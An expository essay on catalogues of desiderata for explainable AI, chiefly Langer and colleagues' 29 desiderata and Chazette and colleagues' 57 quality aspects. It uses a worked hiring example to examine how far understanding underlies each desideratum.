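# Catalogues of what people want from explainable AI, and the part that lack of understanding plays in each

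## What explainable AI is and what a desideratum is

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research aimed at making AI systems understandable to people. Its researchers develop explainability approaches, which are methods or procedures that supply information about a system or its outputs. This might be a list of the inputs that most influenced a decision, or a short set of rules that imitates a much larger model. Most people who ask for such information want it for a further purpose. A bank wants to know that its credit model is lawful, and a doctor wants to know when to overrule a computer's diagnosis. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, call these wants desiderata, and define a desideratum as an interest, goal, expectation, need or demand that someone has regarding an AI system. Typical examples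 are fairness, safety, trust and legal compliance.

The definition is broad enough to include wants that nobody ought to satisfy. Langer and colleagues point out that the driver of an autonomous car will probably want it to favor her own survival in an accident, but in some cases both morality and the law may forbid this. A list of desiderata therefore records what people want, whether or not they should get it.

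### Why some systems are opaque even to their builders

In the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, engineers wrote down the knowledge of a physician or a geologist, for example, in symbols, and the program could print the steps it had taken. The builders of a neural network instead choose an architecture, meaning an arrangement of simple computing units in layers, and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another, until the outputs fit the training data well enough. Nobody writes the rule that leads from input to output. The builders can print every parameter, but the result is a very long list of numbers, none of which need correspond to a reason such as "too little work experience".

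Scale makes this worse. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, attributed the opacity of deep networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and concludes that their opacity is not only due to secrecy or poor documentation. Even if a company published its whole model, readers would still be left with the column of numbers. Training is also hard to reason about. For a linear model, which adds up its inputs with a weight on each, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noted that deep learning offered no such guarantee. He also warned against trusting a model because of its type, because a rule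 list or decision tree can grow so large that a compact neural network is easier to follow.

Papers disagree about how deep the opacity goes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes large language models, and all other systems based on neural networks, as opaque both in practice and in principle. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) gives a more hopeful view, partly because it ties opacity to particular people. It builds on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's analysis, in which a system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements of it that matter for knowledge. The same system can therefore be opaque to one person and transparent to another, and two people can lack different knowledge about it. For many people, the elements that matter do not include the system's parameters.

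The old expert systems support this second view. They printed full traces of their reasoning, but Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) report in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that these traces were often hard for developers to follow and largely unintelligible to end users, because human experts did not recognize the program's way of reasoning.

### Five kinds of stakeholder and one hiring system

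Suppose a company uses an AI system to rank job applicants based on their résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite for an interview. She turns down an applicant called April. A developer maintains the system, and an external auditor called Sam checks whether it meets a particular standard of fairness.

All of these people are stakeholders because they use, build, deploy or regulate a system, or are affected by its outputs. Langer and colleagues distinguish five classes of stakeholder and discuss two example desiderata for each. The hiring case includes a person from each class, and each of them lacks some piece of knowledge.

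| Class | In the hiring case | Wants, for example | Does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The hiring manager | A usable system; trust in the right measure | When to follow the ranking and when to overrule it |
| Developers | The developer | Verification that the system works as intended; good performance | Which inputs or training data lie behind a bad ranking |
| Affected parties | April | Fairness; ethical treatment | What led to her rejection |
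| Deployers | The executives who brought the system in | Acceptance by staff; legal compliance | Whether the system discriminates unlawfully |
| Regulators | Lawmakers and authorities, with Sam close by | Trustworthy systems; accountability | Whether the system as a whole meets the standard, and who answers for an error |

Sam fits the scheme only loosely, because he writes no rules but does some of the watchdog work that Langer and colleagues assign to regulators. They present the classes as prototypes. One person can belong to several, and a novice developer may want different things than an expert does. The division comes mainly from computer science, so it may leave some people out.

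The gaps in the last column also depend on one another. If the ranking of April was a mistake and the manager could not have noticed, blaming the manager alone would ignore the system's part in it. Anyone assigning accountability has to find out both what went wrong inside the model and what the manager could have known.

### Kinds of explanation, and what they are meant to change

Explainability approaches are either ante-hoc or post-hoc. Ante-hoc approaches build a model that a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc approaches extract information from an existing, usually opaque model, for instance by comparing its inputs with its outputs or by fitting a simpler model that approximates it.

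Ante-hoc models can lose predictive power, and Langer and colleagues add that not every system can be built this way and that reading such a model still takes expertise. Post-hoc methods can in principle be applied to any model, but a simpler model that stands in for the original may differ from it. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the system does. Preece and colleagues ask anyone who shows users a post-hoc approximation to tell them clearly that it is an approximation.

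Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, while a global explanation describes the patterns in the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision and may need global ones for science or for detecting bias.

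Two forms of explanation are very common. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. It might show that April's test result counted heavily against her and a gap in her employment counted slightly. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, for example that April would have got an interview if she had two more years of experience. This gives her something to work on before she applies again, but it may not help her judge whether two more years was reasonable to ask for.

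Suppose she does learn that her application was rejected because of the test result. That answers her question but doesn't help Sam much, since he can learn almost nothing from one decision about how the system treats women or older applicants across thousands of cases. Langer and colleagues likewise argue that affected parties tend to care about whether they themselves were treated fairly, which calls for local explanations, while regulators may have broader notions of fairness in mind and need global ones. The same information may therefore not serve two people even when they use the same word for what they want.

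An explanation is supposed to change a person's mental model, the inner picture of how the system works that lets them imagine it running and guess what it will do. This picture is incomplete at first and may be wrong. The manager might suppose, for example, that the system reads a résumé much as she would. Researchers examine mental models by asking people to think aloud or to draw the system, or by giving them an applicant's profile and asking what the system would output. These tests matter because people can be confident that they understand a system when they do not.

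Understanding also varies in degree and in kind. The developer has a far richer mental model of the hiring system than April ever could, but may still not know whether she was rejected for a good reason, which is the one thing she wants to know. That depends partly on what the job requires, and the developer may know little about the job.

### Where the lists came from

Expert-system builders already had two separate reasons for wanting explanations: to test their programs and to win the trust of users. The longer lists appeared when machine learning moved into courts, banks and hospitals. Lipton observed in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what the word meant or why anyone should care, and he collected the motives he found in the literature. There were five:

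- trust;
- causality, or clues about what causes what in the world;
- transferability, meaning that the model still works when conditions change;
- informativeness, or useful material for a human decision-maker;
- fair and ethical decisions.

One of his examples for transferability is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. The model was accurate on its data, and only someone who could see what it had learned would know not to use it that way.

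Lipton concluded that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and covers several distinct ideas. He also saw a common motive, since people ask for interpretation when the score a model optimizes differs from what they care about in real life. His example was a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality, although engineers typically cannot optimize the last two directly.

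Doshi-Velez and Kim generalized this idea a year later. They argued that the need for interpretability comes from incompleteness in how a problem is formalized, which they distinguished from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but an engineer can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Nobody can quantify what is missing when a notion of fairness is too abstract to write into the system, or when a list of dangerous driving situations can never be finished. In such cases, an explanation lets people judge for themselves whether the system is fair or safe.

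Their account also implies that some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because a mistake has no serious consequences or because long study and use have given people enough grounds to rely on the results. They also remarked that researchers on fairness and privacy had found formal criteria for some of their goals and had made good progress without interpretability. If so, a list of desiderata can include an item even though better understanding is only one way to achieve it, and perhaps not the best.

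*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) later described both papers as responses to a lack of consensus and rigor about the definition and aims of the field. In 2018, Preece and colleagues had attributed the lack of consensus to four communities using the same words for different purposes. Developers wanted to test and debug, theorists to learn how neural networks work, ethicists to secure fairness and accountability, and users to decide whether to act on an output. Borrowing a distinction from software engineering, Preece and colleagues suggested that developers and theorists lean toward verification (did we build the system right?) and ethicists and users toward validation (did we build the right system?). They also noticed that the first three communities write nearly all of the literature. Users generally do not contribute to it, although their trust appears on almost every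 list.

In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues surveyed about 400 contributions and compiled the fullest of the early lists, a table of nine goals, each with its main audience. It includes Lipton's five, with trust changed to trustworthiness, and adds confidence (roughly, that the model is stable and reliable), accessibility for non-experts, interactivity and privacy awareness. Informativeness was the most common argument in the papers. The table lists nine references for trustworthiness, which several authors had called the primary aim of explainable AI, and one for privacy awareness. Almost none of the papers were in full agreement on what an explainable model should achieve. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are weak evidence of what matters to someone in April's position.

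These early lists have given way to the longer catalogues of 2021, but it is still unclear whether lack of understanding is one problem that recurs across the lists or several problems with the same name. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that the literature has not sufficiently explained why opacity is a problem, when it is one, and for whom. Lipton's paper could support two quite different answers. One is that the same lack lies behind every item, so that people who could see what the system is doing would be better able to deal with fairness, safety, trust and the rest. The other is that April, Sam, the manager and the developer each lack something different, and the phrase "lack of understanding" makes their problems look more alike than they are. The answer matters in practice because a company with money for one explanation tool would like to know how many of these people it will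 help.

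## The two catalogues of 2021 and the lists that followed

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed nine goals for explainable AI in 2019. In 2021, Langer and colleagues published a table of 29 desiderata, and Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, in *Exploring Explainability*, listed 57 software qualities that explanations may improve or harm. The two 2021 catalogues overlap heavily, but they count different things, and understanding plays a different part in each.

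### Twenty-nine desiderata and the evidence for them

Langer and colleagues used a term search to find more than 100 peer-reviewed papers that present explainable AI as indispensable for satisfying some desideratum. They extracted 29 desiderata from these papers, listed alphabetically from acceptance to verification. Each has a one-line description, which they call tentative, and a note of the stakeholders most likely to want it.

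The number of desiderata varies widely among the five classes of stakeholder. By a count of the preprint's table, users have 13, including autonomy, privacy and usability, and share some of the 13 with another class. Developers and regulators have eight each, such as accuracy and robustness for developers and accountability and transparency for regulators. Deployers have acceptance, legal compliance, safety and trust. Affected parties have only fairness, informed consent and morality, apart from security, which the table assigns to every class.

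April therefore has the shortest list, and privacy is not on it, although the system reads her résumé. Little can be concluded from this, because where a paper did not name the stakeholders, Langer and colleagues assigned them on what they describe as mostly common-sense grounds.

The table also sorts the papers behind each desideratum into four columns by the evidence they offer:

- no empirical investigation, only a claim or proposal;
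- empirical evidence, for example that an explainability approach affected how satisfied the desideratum was;
- mixed evidence, for example that some approaches had a positive effect and others had none;
- inconclusive evidence, for example an effect that was not statistically significant.

Trust has by far the longest row in the preprint's table, with 78 papers. Of these, 67 connect explainability with trust but do not investigate the connection. Among the 11 that do, two have positive evidence, three have mixed evidence and six have inconclusive evidence. A reader could easily mistake the 78 references next to the word "trust" for 78 findings. The inconclusive results do not prove that explanations fail, because the studies may have been too small or the explanations poor. The stated goal, to "calibrate appropriate trust", is also demanding, because a study showing only that an explanation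 raised people's trust would leave open whether the system deserved it.

No other row has more than 35 papers. In 15 of the 29 rows, including legal compliance, safety, privacy and morality, all the papers are in a single column, almost certainly the one for untested claims. Three of the 34 papers on fairness have some empirical result. One reason so few claims have been tested is that computer scientists have mostly built new explainability approaches without checking whether they help anyone. Langer and colleagues note that only a minority of the papers on such approaches evaluate them.

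The count of 29 is also uncertain, because Langer and colleagues took most of the names straight from their sources, and they warn that different authors may use two words for one desideratum or one word for two. For example, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues used "confidence" for a model that is stable and reliable, whereas in the 2021 table it refers to people who feel confident when they use a system. Accuracy and performance have separate rows, even though Langer and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as one measure of performance. They expected others to refine and extend the list. They also called for research into whether the stakeholders care about these things, which most of the sources only assert.

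### Fifty-seven qualities that explanations can help or harm

Chazette and colleagues wrote for requirements engineers, who work out what software has to do and how well it has to do it. Engineers call requirements of the second kind, such as speed, security and ease of use, non-functional requirements. Chazette and colleagues treat explainability as another non-functional requirement and ask how it affects the others. They call anything it might affect a "quality aspect".

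Chazette, Brunotte and Speith report in *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"* that they screened nearly 20,000 papers from 18 journals, conferences and workshops, mainly in software engineering, human-computer interaction and philosophy, and kept 104. A third of these 104 came from one series of workshops on explainable AI between 2017 and 2019. They then used snowballing, following up the references in each paper and the later papers that cite it, until further papers gave them no new concepts. This added 125 papers, for a total of 229.

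The three researchers selected papers independently and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters agree on everything. Kappa was 0.81 for the manual search and 0.87 for the snowballing, so they mostly agreed on which papers to include. The papers themselves are a less reliable basis for the catalogue, because about half are secondary studies, which review other people's work. A claim that began in one experiment, or in none, can therefore reach the catalogue through several surveys.

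To identify qualities in the papers, the researchers first labeled passages in words close to the original. They then grouped similar labels and matched the groups to an existing list of non-functional requirements, choosing their own name when nothing on the list fit. They included an effect from the literature in the catalogue only if at least three sources mentioned it. Each effect has a polarity, which is positive if explainability improves the quality and negative if explainability harms it.

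Two workshops followed. In the first, six philosophers and psychologists discussed how to define explainability. In the second, seven requirements engineers discussed the qualities. The engineers had received the list in advance, without the polarities. They had also received sketches of several systems and noted what effect explainability might have in each. Chazette and colleagues report that the engineers could relate to all the polarities from the literature. This is a fairly weak test, because the engineers had heard the findings before they endorsed them.

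The engineers' own additions are more informative, because people who build systems evidently think of drawbacks that researchers on explanation tend to leave out. Six qualities came only from the engineers' workshop: adaptability, complexity, extensibility, maintainability, portability and real-time capability. The catalogue lists positive effects of explainability on two of them and negative effects on all six. For example, if lending rules change, a bank may have to revise the explanation module along with the rest of its software.

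Chazette and colleagues arrange most of the qualities in four dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of qualities | Examples and their polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Users' needs | 18 | User control (positive); usability (both) |
| Cultural values, laws and norms | 7 | Fairness (positive); accountability (positive) |
| Domain aspects and corporate values | 9 | Safety (both); trade secrets (negative) |
| Project constraints and system aspects | 17 | Debugging (positive); development cost (negative) |

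The other six apply to all four dimensions. Transparency and understandability are foundations, while trustworthiness, trust, confidence and acceptance are overarching goals.

In the literature and the workshop combined, explainability has only positive effects on 36 qualities, only negative effects on seven, and both on 14. Debugging benefits because explanations can help developers find and fix errors, including biases that a model has learned from its data. User control also benefits, because a person who knows the reasons for an output can better judge whether to accept or reject it. The negative effects include revealing how a company's model works when the company would rather keep that secret, and the time and money it takes to build an explanation module. The effect on privacy can be positive or negative. Developers may learn from an explanation that a harmless-looking input is correlated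 with sensitive information, and remove that input, but the explanation may itself disclose something sensitive.

A positive polarity can describe a bad outcome. Persuasiveness has a positive polarity because explanations can make users more likely to adopt a system's recommendations. User effectiveness has a negative polarity as well as a positive one because explanations can lead users to agree with incorrect suggestions. The same event could be an example of both greater persuasiveness and reduced effectiveness, as when a neat list of reasons persuades the hiring manager to accept a bad ranking.

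The polarities also don't show how many papers support them. In the supplement, Chazette and colleagues cite 100 papers for a positive effect on trust and 12 for a negative one, and 11 of the 12 are also among the 100. For accuracy, they cite seven for a positive effect and 15 for a negative one. The catalogue gives both qualities just a plus and a minus from the literature. All seven qualities under culture and law have only a plus, but that may be because too few authors looked for harm to fairness or accountability.

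### What makes a system explainable

The authors in the review disagreed about what a system should explain, to whom and in what circumstances. Chazette and colleagues therefore left these as variables. On their definition, a system S is explainable with respect to an aspect X, relative to an addressee A in a context C, if and only if there is an entity E that enables A to understand X in C by giving a body of information I. They call E the explainer and I the explanation. For April, the variables might be as follows:

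| Variable | April's case |
|---|---|
| System (S) | The company's ranking system |
| Aspect (X) | The decision to rank her too low for an interview |
| Addressee (A) | April, who has no technical training |
| Context (C) | At home after the rejection, with time to read and another application to write |
| Explainer (E) | The part of the system that writes feedback to applicants |
| Information (I) | A statement that her test result counted heavily against her and a gap in her employment counted slightly |

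Whether the system is explainable now depends partly on April. If she reads the statement and still doesn't understand why she did not get an interview, the statement has not made the system explainable to her in that respect, however accurate it is. Even if she does understand, the system may not be explainable to Sam, the auditor, who wants to understand how it treats whole groups. The hiring manager may want to understand the same decision as April but have 40 applicants to get through before lunch, and Chazette and colleagues count time pressure as part of the context.

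They found nine kinds of aspect in the literature, including a system's internal parameters, behavior, performance and knowledge of the user. Asking whether a system is explainable therefore makes little sense until someone fills in the variables, and each way of filling them in describes a different possible lack of understanding. The verb "understand" stays the same throughout, which lets engineers test the result with questionnaires or usability tests. But April and Sam may need different kinds of understanding, and a test for one may not suit the other.

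The definition does not explicitly require the information to be true. Suppose the feedback attributes the decision to April's test result, but the model relied mainly on where she lives. She might feel that she understands the decision and spend weeks practicing for the test. Whether the definition excludes this case depends on whether anyone can understand a decision through a false account of it.

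### What each catalogue has that the other lacks

All but three of the 29 desiderata have at least a near counterpart among the 57 qualities. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Speith is an author of both catalogues, and Chazette and colleagues took their stakeholder classes from Langer and colleagues.

The three exceptions are autonomy, informed consent and responsibility. They concern a person's standing to make her own decisions, agree to things or answer for them, and would be hard for an engineer to specify as properties of software. Responsibility is not entirely missing, since Chazette and colleagues filed passages about it under accountability. Langer and colleagues also list the wish for useful systems, but the closest quality in the other catalogue is perceived usefulness, which an explanation could raise without making the system more useful.

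The items that appear only in the longer catalogue mostly concern the builder and the business, such as development cost, maintainability, trade secrets and customer loyalty. They appear there because Chazette and colleagues list qualities of software, and an engineer can record that explanations slow a system down whether or not anyone has complained. This suits a checklist for engineers who have to notice conflicts between requirements before they build anything. Langer and colleagues list desiderata instead. Each desideratum belongs to somebody, so readers can ask who wants it and whether they should have it, which suits a list meant to help researchers choose and evaluate explainability approaches.

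The difference between the two catalogues matters most for harm. Langer and colleagues' table of 29 desiderata has no column for studies in which explanations made things worse, though they discuss such cases in the text. One is close to April's. A person may ask why she scored badly on a personnel selection test, but the explanation might enable people to game the test, which would make it worthless. They give this as a reason why some desiderata may not be justified. Chazette and colleagues' catalogue lists the risk of gaming as a negative effect on security, so an engineer can weigh it against the benefits of telling applicants more.

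Langer and colleagues separate tested claims from untested ones but have no systematic record of harm. Chazette and colleagues record harm, but a plus or minus in their catalogue may be based on experiments or on opinion. An executive who wants to know whether explanations will make hiring fairer, what harm they might do, and what evidence there is would need both catalogues and still have to read many of the underlying papers.

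### Understanding as a route and as an item

Langer and colleagues deliberately leave understanding out of the 29 desiderata. They object to treating it as just one outcome among many. In their model, explanatory information satisfies any desideratum through understanding.

Some rows still come close to it. Education here means learning how to use a system and what its peculiarities are, and verification means being able to evaluate whether the system does what it should. Twelve of the 29 descriptions begin with "assess and increase", as in assessing and increasing a system's fairness. Assessing is plainly a matter of understanding, but increasing need not be, since Sam could understand that the ranking is unfair to older applicants and have no power to change it.

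Chazette and colleagues list understandability as a quality and use the word "understand" in their definition of explainability. Their supplement lists 60 papers for a positive effect of explainability on understandability and three for a negative one. The negative effect is puzzling at first, because if a system is explainable only when somebody gains understanding, it is hard to see how explainability could make it less understandable.

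There are at least two ways to make sense of the claim that explainability can confuse people. Explainability is relative to an addressee and an aspect, so information that enables the developer to understand the model might leave April more confused. Or the papers may use "explainability" more loosely, for any system that displays explanations, and those explanations can be confusing. Either way, engineers should not assume that adding explanations will make a system easier for everyone to understand.

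Even if a lack of understanding lies behind all 29 desiderata in the shorter catalogue, it cannot lie behind all 57 qualities in the longer one. Some of those qualities concern the effects of adding an explanation module, which can raise development costs or slow a system down. Neither problem comes from a lack of understanding, and a clearer explanation would not eliminate either problem.

### Lists since the catalogues

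Later researchers have mostly tried to sort the items or start from a different question. Harini Suresh and colleagues, also in 2021, distinguished people's long-term goals from the more immediate objectives and tasks that serve them. For the hiring manager, well-calibrated trust would be a goal, and deciding whether to overrule one applicant's ranking would be a task. The two catalogues list goals and tasks together, with trust a few rows away from debugging.

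In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked users what they did not understand, instead of asking researchers what explanations are good for. Each of the 84 participants named the three pieces of software they had used most recently and described what had confused or frustrated them. Droste and colleagues did not ask directly whether people wanted explanations, because people tend to say yes. Three raters identified 315 needs for explanation in the answers, some explicit and some implied by remarks such as that a function was not obvious.

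Half of the needs (50.5%) concerned interaction, mostly how to do a task such as sorting e-mails into folders automatically. Another 30.2% concerned the system's behavior, including crashes and other surprises, but only 4.8% of all needs concerned the algorithm itself. The remaining needs concerned specialist terms and other domain knowledge, privacy and security, or the user interface. The taxonomy has no category for fairness or accountability.

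The survey suggests that much of what users fail to understand about software lies outside the model, where most explainability approaches don't help. The hiring manager may be less puzzled by the neural network's weights than by a button labeled "normalize scores". But the survey doesn't show that people care little about how algorithms work. The participants were all users, talking mainly about messengers, e-mail, office programs and websites. None was surveyed as someone in April's position, and people rarely ask about an algorithm whose influence they haven't noticed.

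Other researchers work on self-explainable systems, which are supposed to explain their own behavior without a separate tool. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies and finds that most approaches exist only as concepts, with no standard way to evaluate them. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) lists nine requirements for such a system under the general one that it be explainable. For example, the system must have the means to produce explanations, and models of the user and the situation from which to derive them. The people it addresses must be able to understand both the presentation and the content of the explanations. The system should also be able to vary their timing and scope.

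These are demands on the explanation. Trust and satisfaction appear only as goals that an explanation may serve, so the list covers a different stage of the process from the two catalogues. Leue and colleagues compared earlier definitions, including that of Chazette and colleagues, and revised them so that an explanation consists of "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to someone's understanding. This would settle the case of April and the false feedback, because a false statement would not count as an explanation. It may also exclude too much. Post-hoc explanations of neural networks are often approximations that nobody can prove correct, so under a strict reading these would not count as explanations either. The researchers also tested the nine requirements only lightly, against two traffic scenarios of their own, one with a commuter and one with the driver of an emergency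 vehicle.

*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026) contains the most direct successor to the table of 29 desiderata. Hermanns also co-authored the earlier table. The new vocabulary has 43 desiderata, including 27 of the original 29 under the same or nearly the same name. Most of the additions, such as faithfulness, accessibility and scalability, describe explanations or the methods that produce them. Robustness now appears twice, once for the AI system and once for the explanation method.

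Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier lists put technical, psychological and legal items on the same level, and they sort each desideratum in three ways. Its target is what has to change to satisfy it: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Its functional role is the reason for wanting it, such as gaining knowledge, guiding action or preventing harm. Its mode of justification is the type of ground it rests on, such as a measurable fact or an ethical norm. They also graph which desiderata depend on which others.

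Of these, the target is probably the most useful for a company with one budget. Fairness is mainly a property of the AI system, so developers have to change its design or training to achieve it, and Zhang and colleagues warn against trying to fix a biased system through its explanations alone. Trust concerns a person's state of mind, and accountability depends on an organization's procedures. The same explanation tool might contribute to all three, but each would also require someone to do something else.

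The 43 include understandability, which Langer and colleagues had kept off their list, and interpretability. The same term can still mean different things in different studies. "Complexity" here means that an explanation should be no more complicated than necessary, whereas the engineers in Hannover used the word for the tangled code that an explanation module adds. Zhang and colleagues based their classification on their own reading of the sources and settled disagreements by discussion. They acknowledge that other experts might divide the desiderata differently and that the scheme has not yet been tested empirically on a large scale.

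## The view that every desideratum is reached through understanding

Langer and colleagues left understanding off their list because they think an explanation helps with fairness, safety or usability only if it helps somebody understand the system better. If they are right, April, Sam, the manager and the developer do share a problem, although each may need to understand something different.

The idea is older than the 2021 catalogue. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) traced the need for an explanation to a lack of understanding, which might concern an event, a decision or how to achieve a goal with the system. One example was a driver who wonders why the fastest route doesn't continue over the freeway. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) applied the idea to computer hardware and called all desiderata "downstream" goals, which people reach by first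 understanding the system.

### From explanation tool to satisfied desideratum

In the model of Langer and colleagues, the process starts with a desideratum that is not yet satisfied. Suppose April wants to know whether her rejection was fair. The model then has four steps:

1. An explainability approach provides explanatory information, such as a list of the inputs that counted against her.
2. April reads the list and thinks about it, which facilitates her understanding of the decision.
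3. Her changed understanding affects how far her desideratum is satisfied.
4. The result feeds back into the process. If she still can't judge the decision, the company has a reason to adjust the approach or replace it.

The word "affects" in the third step includes negative effects, since better understanding can leave a person worse off in some respect.

Context changes how much understanding the information produces, which is the second step, and how much that understanding helps, which is the third. Time pressure and the addressee matter in the second step, as they do in Chazette and colleagues' definition. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) also notes that the degree of understanding varies with the recipient. The desideratum matters in this step too, because someone looking for bias will read a list of inputs differently from someone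 who wants to improve accuracy.

Langer and colleagues suggest that, in the third step, people need more understanding when money, relationships, or moral or legal rights are at risk, and that less may be enough otherwise. They also expect understanding to matter more after an unfavorable outcome, because people who get what they want have less reason to ask how the decision was made. The amount of understanding needed to satisfy the desideratum of fairness therefore varies from case to case.

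Some stakeholders never deal with the system directly. A developer might use an explanation tool and then explain the system to Sam in plain language. The process then takes place twice, because the developer has to understand the system well enough to explain it before Sam can understand it well enough to judge it. If Sam's report is wrong, the mistake may have come from either round.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a related model. A user receives some instruction and forms an initial mental model of the system. Experience with the system, including its explanations, refines this mental model, which should improve performance and lead to appropriate trust and reliance. In both models, explanations produce their benefits through the person's understanding of the system.

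The two models differ mainly in whose benefits they cover. Hoffman and colleagues wanted to measure how well a user and a system work together, for example at classifying images, so their model ends in performance and trust. Langer and colleagues allow for any desideratum of any stakeholder. This matters for April, who doesn't use the hiring system and has no performance to measure. The earlier model also doesn't distinguish whether a system has a property from whether anyone can tell that it does.

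Hoffman and colleagues present the links in their model as hypotheses, with reason. They mention research on a simulated industrial process in which operators could perform well with limited or even incorrect understanding, so good performance does not prove that understanding produced it. In the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they call their early model "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model, though they still use it to decide what to measure.

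### Having a fair system and knowing that it is fair

Langer and colleagues argue that the satisfaction of any desideratum has two sides, substantial and epistemic. For fairness, substantial satisfaction means that the system is in fact fair. Epistemic satisfaction means that a particular person is in a position to know or assess whether, and how far, the system is fair. The term "epistemic satisfaction" is slightly misleading, because the person has it even if they find out that the system is unfair.

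Epistemic satisfaction, as Langer and colleagues use the term, also has little to do with feeling satisfied. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) had used it for a user's impression that her search for an explanation has succeeded. April could have that impression after reading a false account of her rejection, but she would not be epistemically satisfied in Langer and colleagues' sense, because she would be in no position to judge the decision. Questionnaires can easily miss this difference. Hoffman and colleagues developed a scale for "explanation satisfaction" that measures how far users feel they understand a system. They warn in the 2023 version that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

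How closely the two sides are linked depends on the desideratum. Langer and colleagues give autonomy as an example in which both increase together. If the hiring manager understands why the system ranks one applicant above another, she can assess how much freedom she has to make up her own mind. That understanding also lets her decide more independently, so the explanation increases both her autonomy and her knowledge of it.

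Compliance with ethical principles is different. A regulator with enough information can judge whether a system complies, but that judgment does not change how ethical the system is. Explanation can help only indirectly, by revealing faults that somebody then corrects. Usability lies between these two cases. Knowing more about a system makes it somewhat easier to use, but if the design is bad enough, the developers may have to redesign it.

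Trust is harder to classify. Langer and colleagues note that a person who understands little about a system may trust it too much. When she learns where it tends to fail, she can better assess how far to trust it, but her actual trust may fall. They describe this as a gain on the epistemic side and a possible loss on the substantial side. This doesn't fit well with their own table, which lists the goal as *appropriate* trust. If the system deserves less trust, then a fall in trust is what she needed. It is a loss only for someone who wants her to trust the system whatever its faults, as the executives who bought it might.

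### An invented example with numbers

Suppose 1,000 people under 50 and 500 people aged 50 or over apply to April's company, and the manager always follows the ranking. The company invites 300 of the younger applicants (30%) and 90 of the older ones (18%). April is in the older group. Sam's standard of fairness requires equal invitation rates.

Suppose also that the system has learned to put anyone below a certain score on the cognitive ability test near the bottom of the ranking. The test has a strict time limit, and 900 of the younger applicants but only 270 of the older ones reach that score. The company invites a third of those who reach it in each group, and nobody else. The system doesn't receive anyone's age.

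| Person | What she or he can come to know | What this makes possible | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Her test score led to her rejection | She can ask for a review, or question the time limit | She is still rejected, and she can't see the two rates from her own case |
| Sam | The rates are 30% and 18%, so the system fails his standard | He can report the failure | The rates are the same the next day |
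| The developer | The cutoff on the test produces the gap | She can build and test a version without it | Nothing changes until the company uses the new version |

All three have gained some epistemic satisfaction, but the system is no fairer. Now suppose that the developer removes the cutoff and the rates turn out equal. With the same 390 interviews, the company would invite 26% of each group, or 260 younger and 130 older applicants. That is forty more older applicants than before. The new software produced this change, and the developer knew what to alter because of her understanding.

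Langer and colleagues say that epistemic satisfaction often *enables* substantial satisfaction. That reasonably describes what the developer did, but there are other ways to reach 26%. The company could have reserved interviews for each group without knowing about the cutoff, although that might be unlawful in some places. It would have needed to know the two rates, but not what caused them.

The numbers also don't show whether the original system was unfair. The executives might argue that the time limit is legitimate because the job requires fast work. Sam's standard rules out this defense, but another notion of fairness might allow it. So Langer and colleagues want people to decide what kind of fairness they expect before anyone chooses an explanation tool. To decide, they need to understand fairness and the job, and no explanation of the ranking system can give them that understanding.

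### The argument and the premise that carries it

Langer and colleagues make their argument in ordinary prose. It can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every desideratum has an epistemic side, because stakeholders want to know whether and how far it is satisfied.
2. Explanatory information can contribute to this epistemic side in every case.
3. It does so by improving somebody's understanding of the system.
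4. Therefore, understanding is "the pivotal point for all endeavors of satisfying desiderata".

The conclusion also relies on the claim about enabling. Without it, the premises would show at most that understanding is pivotal for *knowing* whether a system is fair or safe, and most people also want the system to be fair and safe.

The first premise is plausible, since almost anyone who wants a safe system would also like to know whether they have one. The second is less plausible for a few items on the list, such as satisfaction and confidence. A manager usually knows whether she is satisfied with a system without any information about how it works, and executives can find out whether their staff are satisfied by asking them. The premise still holds, mostly because "can contribute" is such a weak claim.

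The argument depends mostly on the third premise. As a statement about how explanations work, it is hard to deny, because a chart that April can't read won't help her judge anything. But the conclusion follows only if people cannot get epistemic satisfaction *without* understanding the system, which is a stronger claim. Sam found the rates of 30% and 18% by counting invitations. He didn't need an explanation tool and may never have heard of the cutoff.

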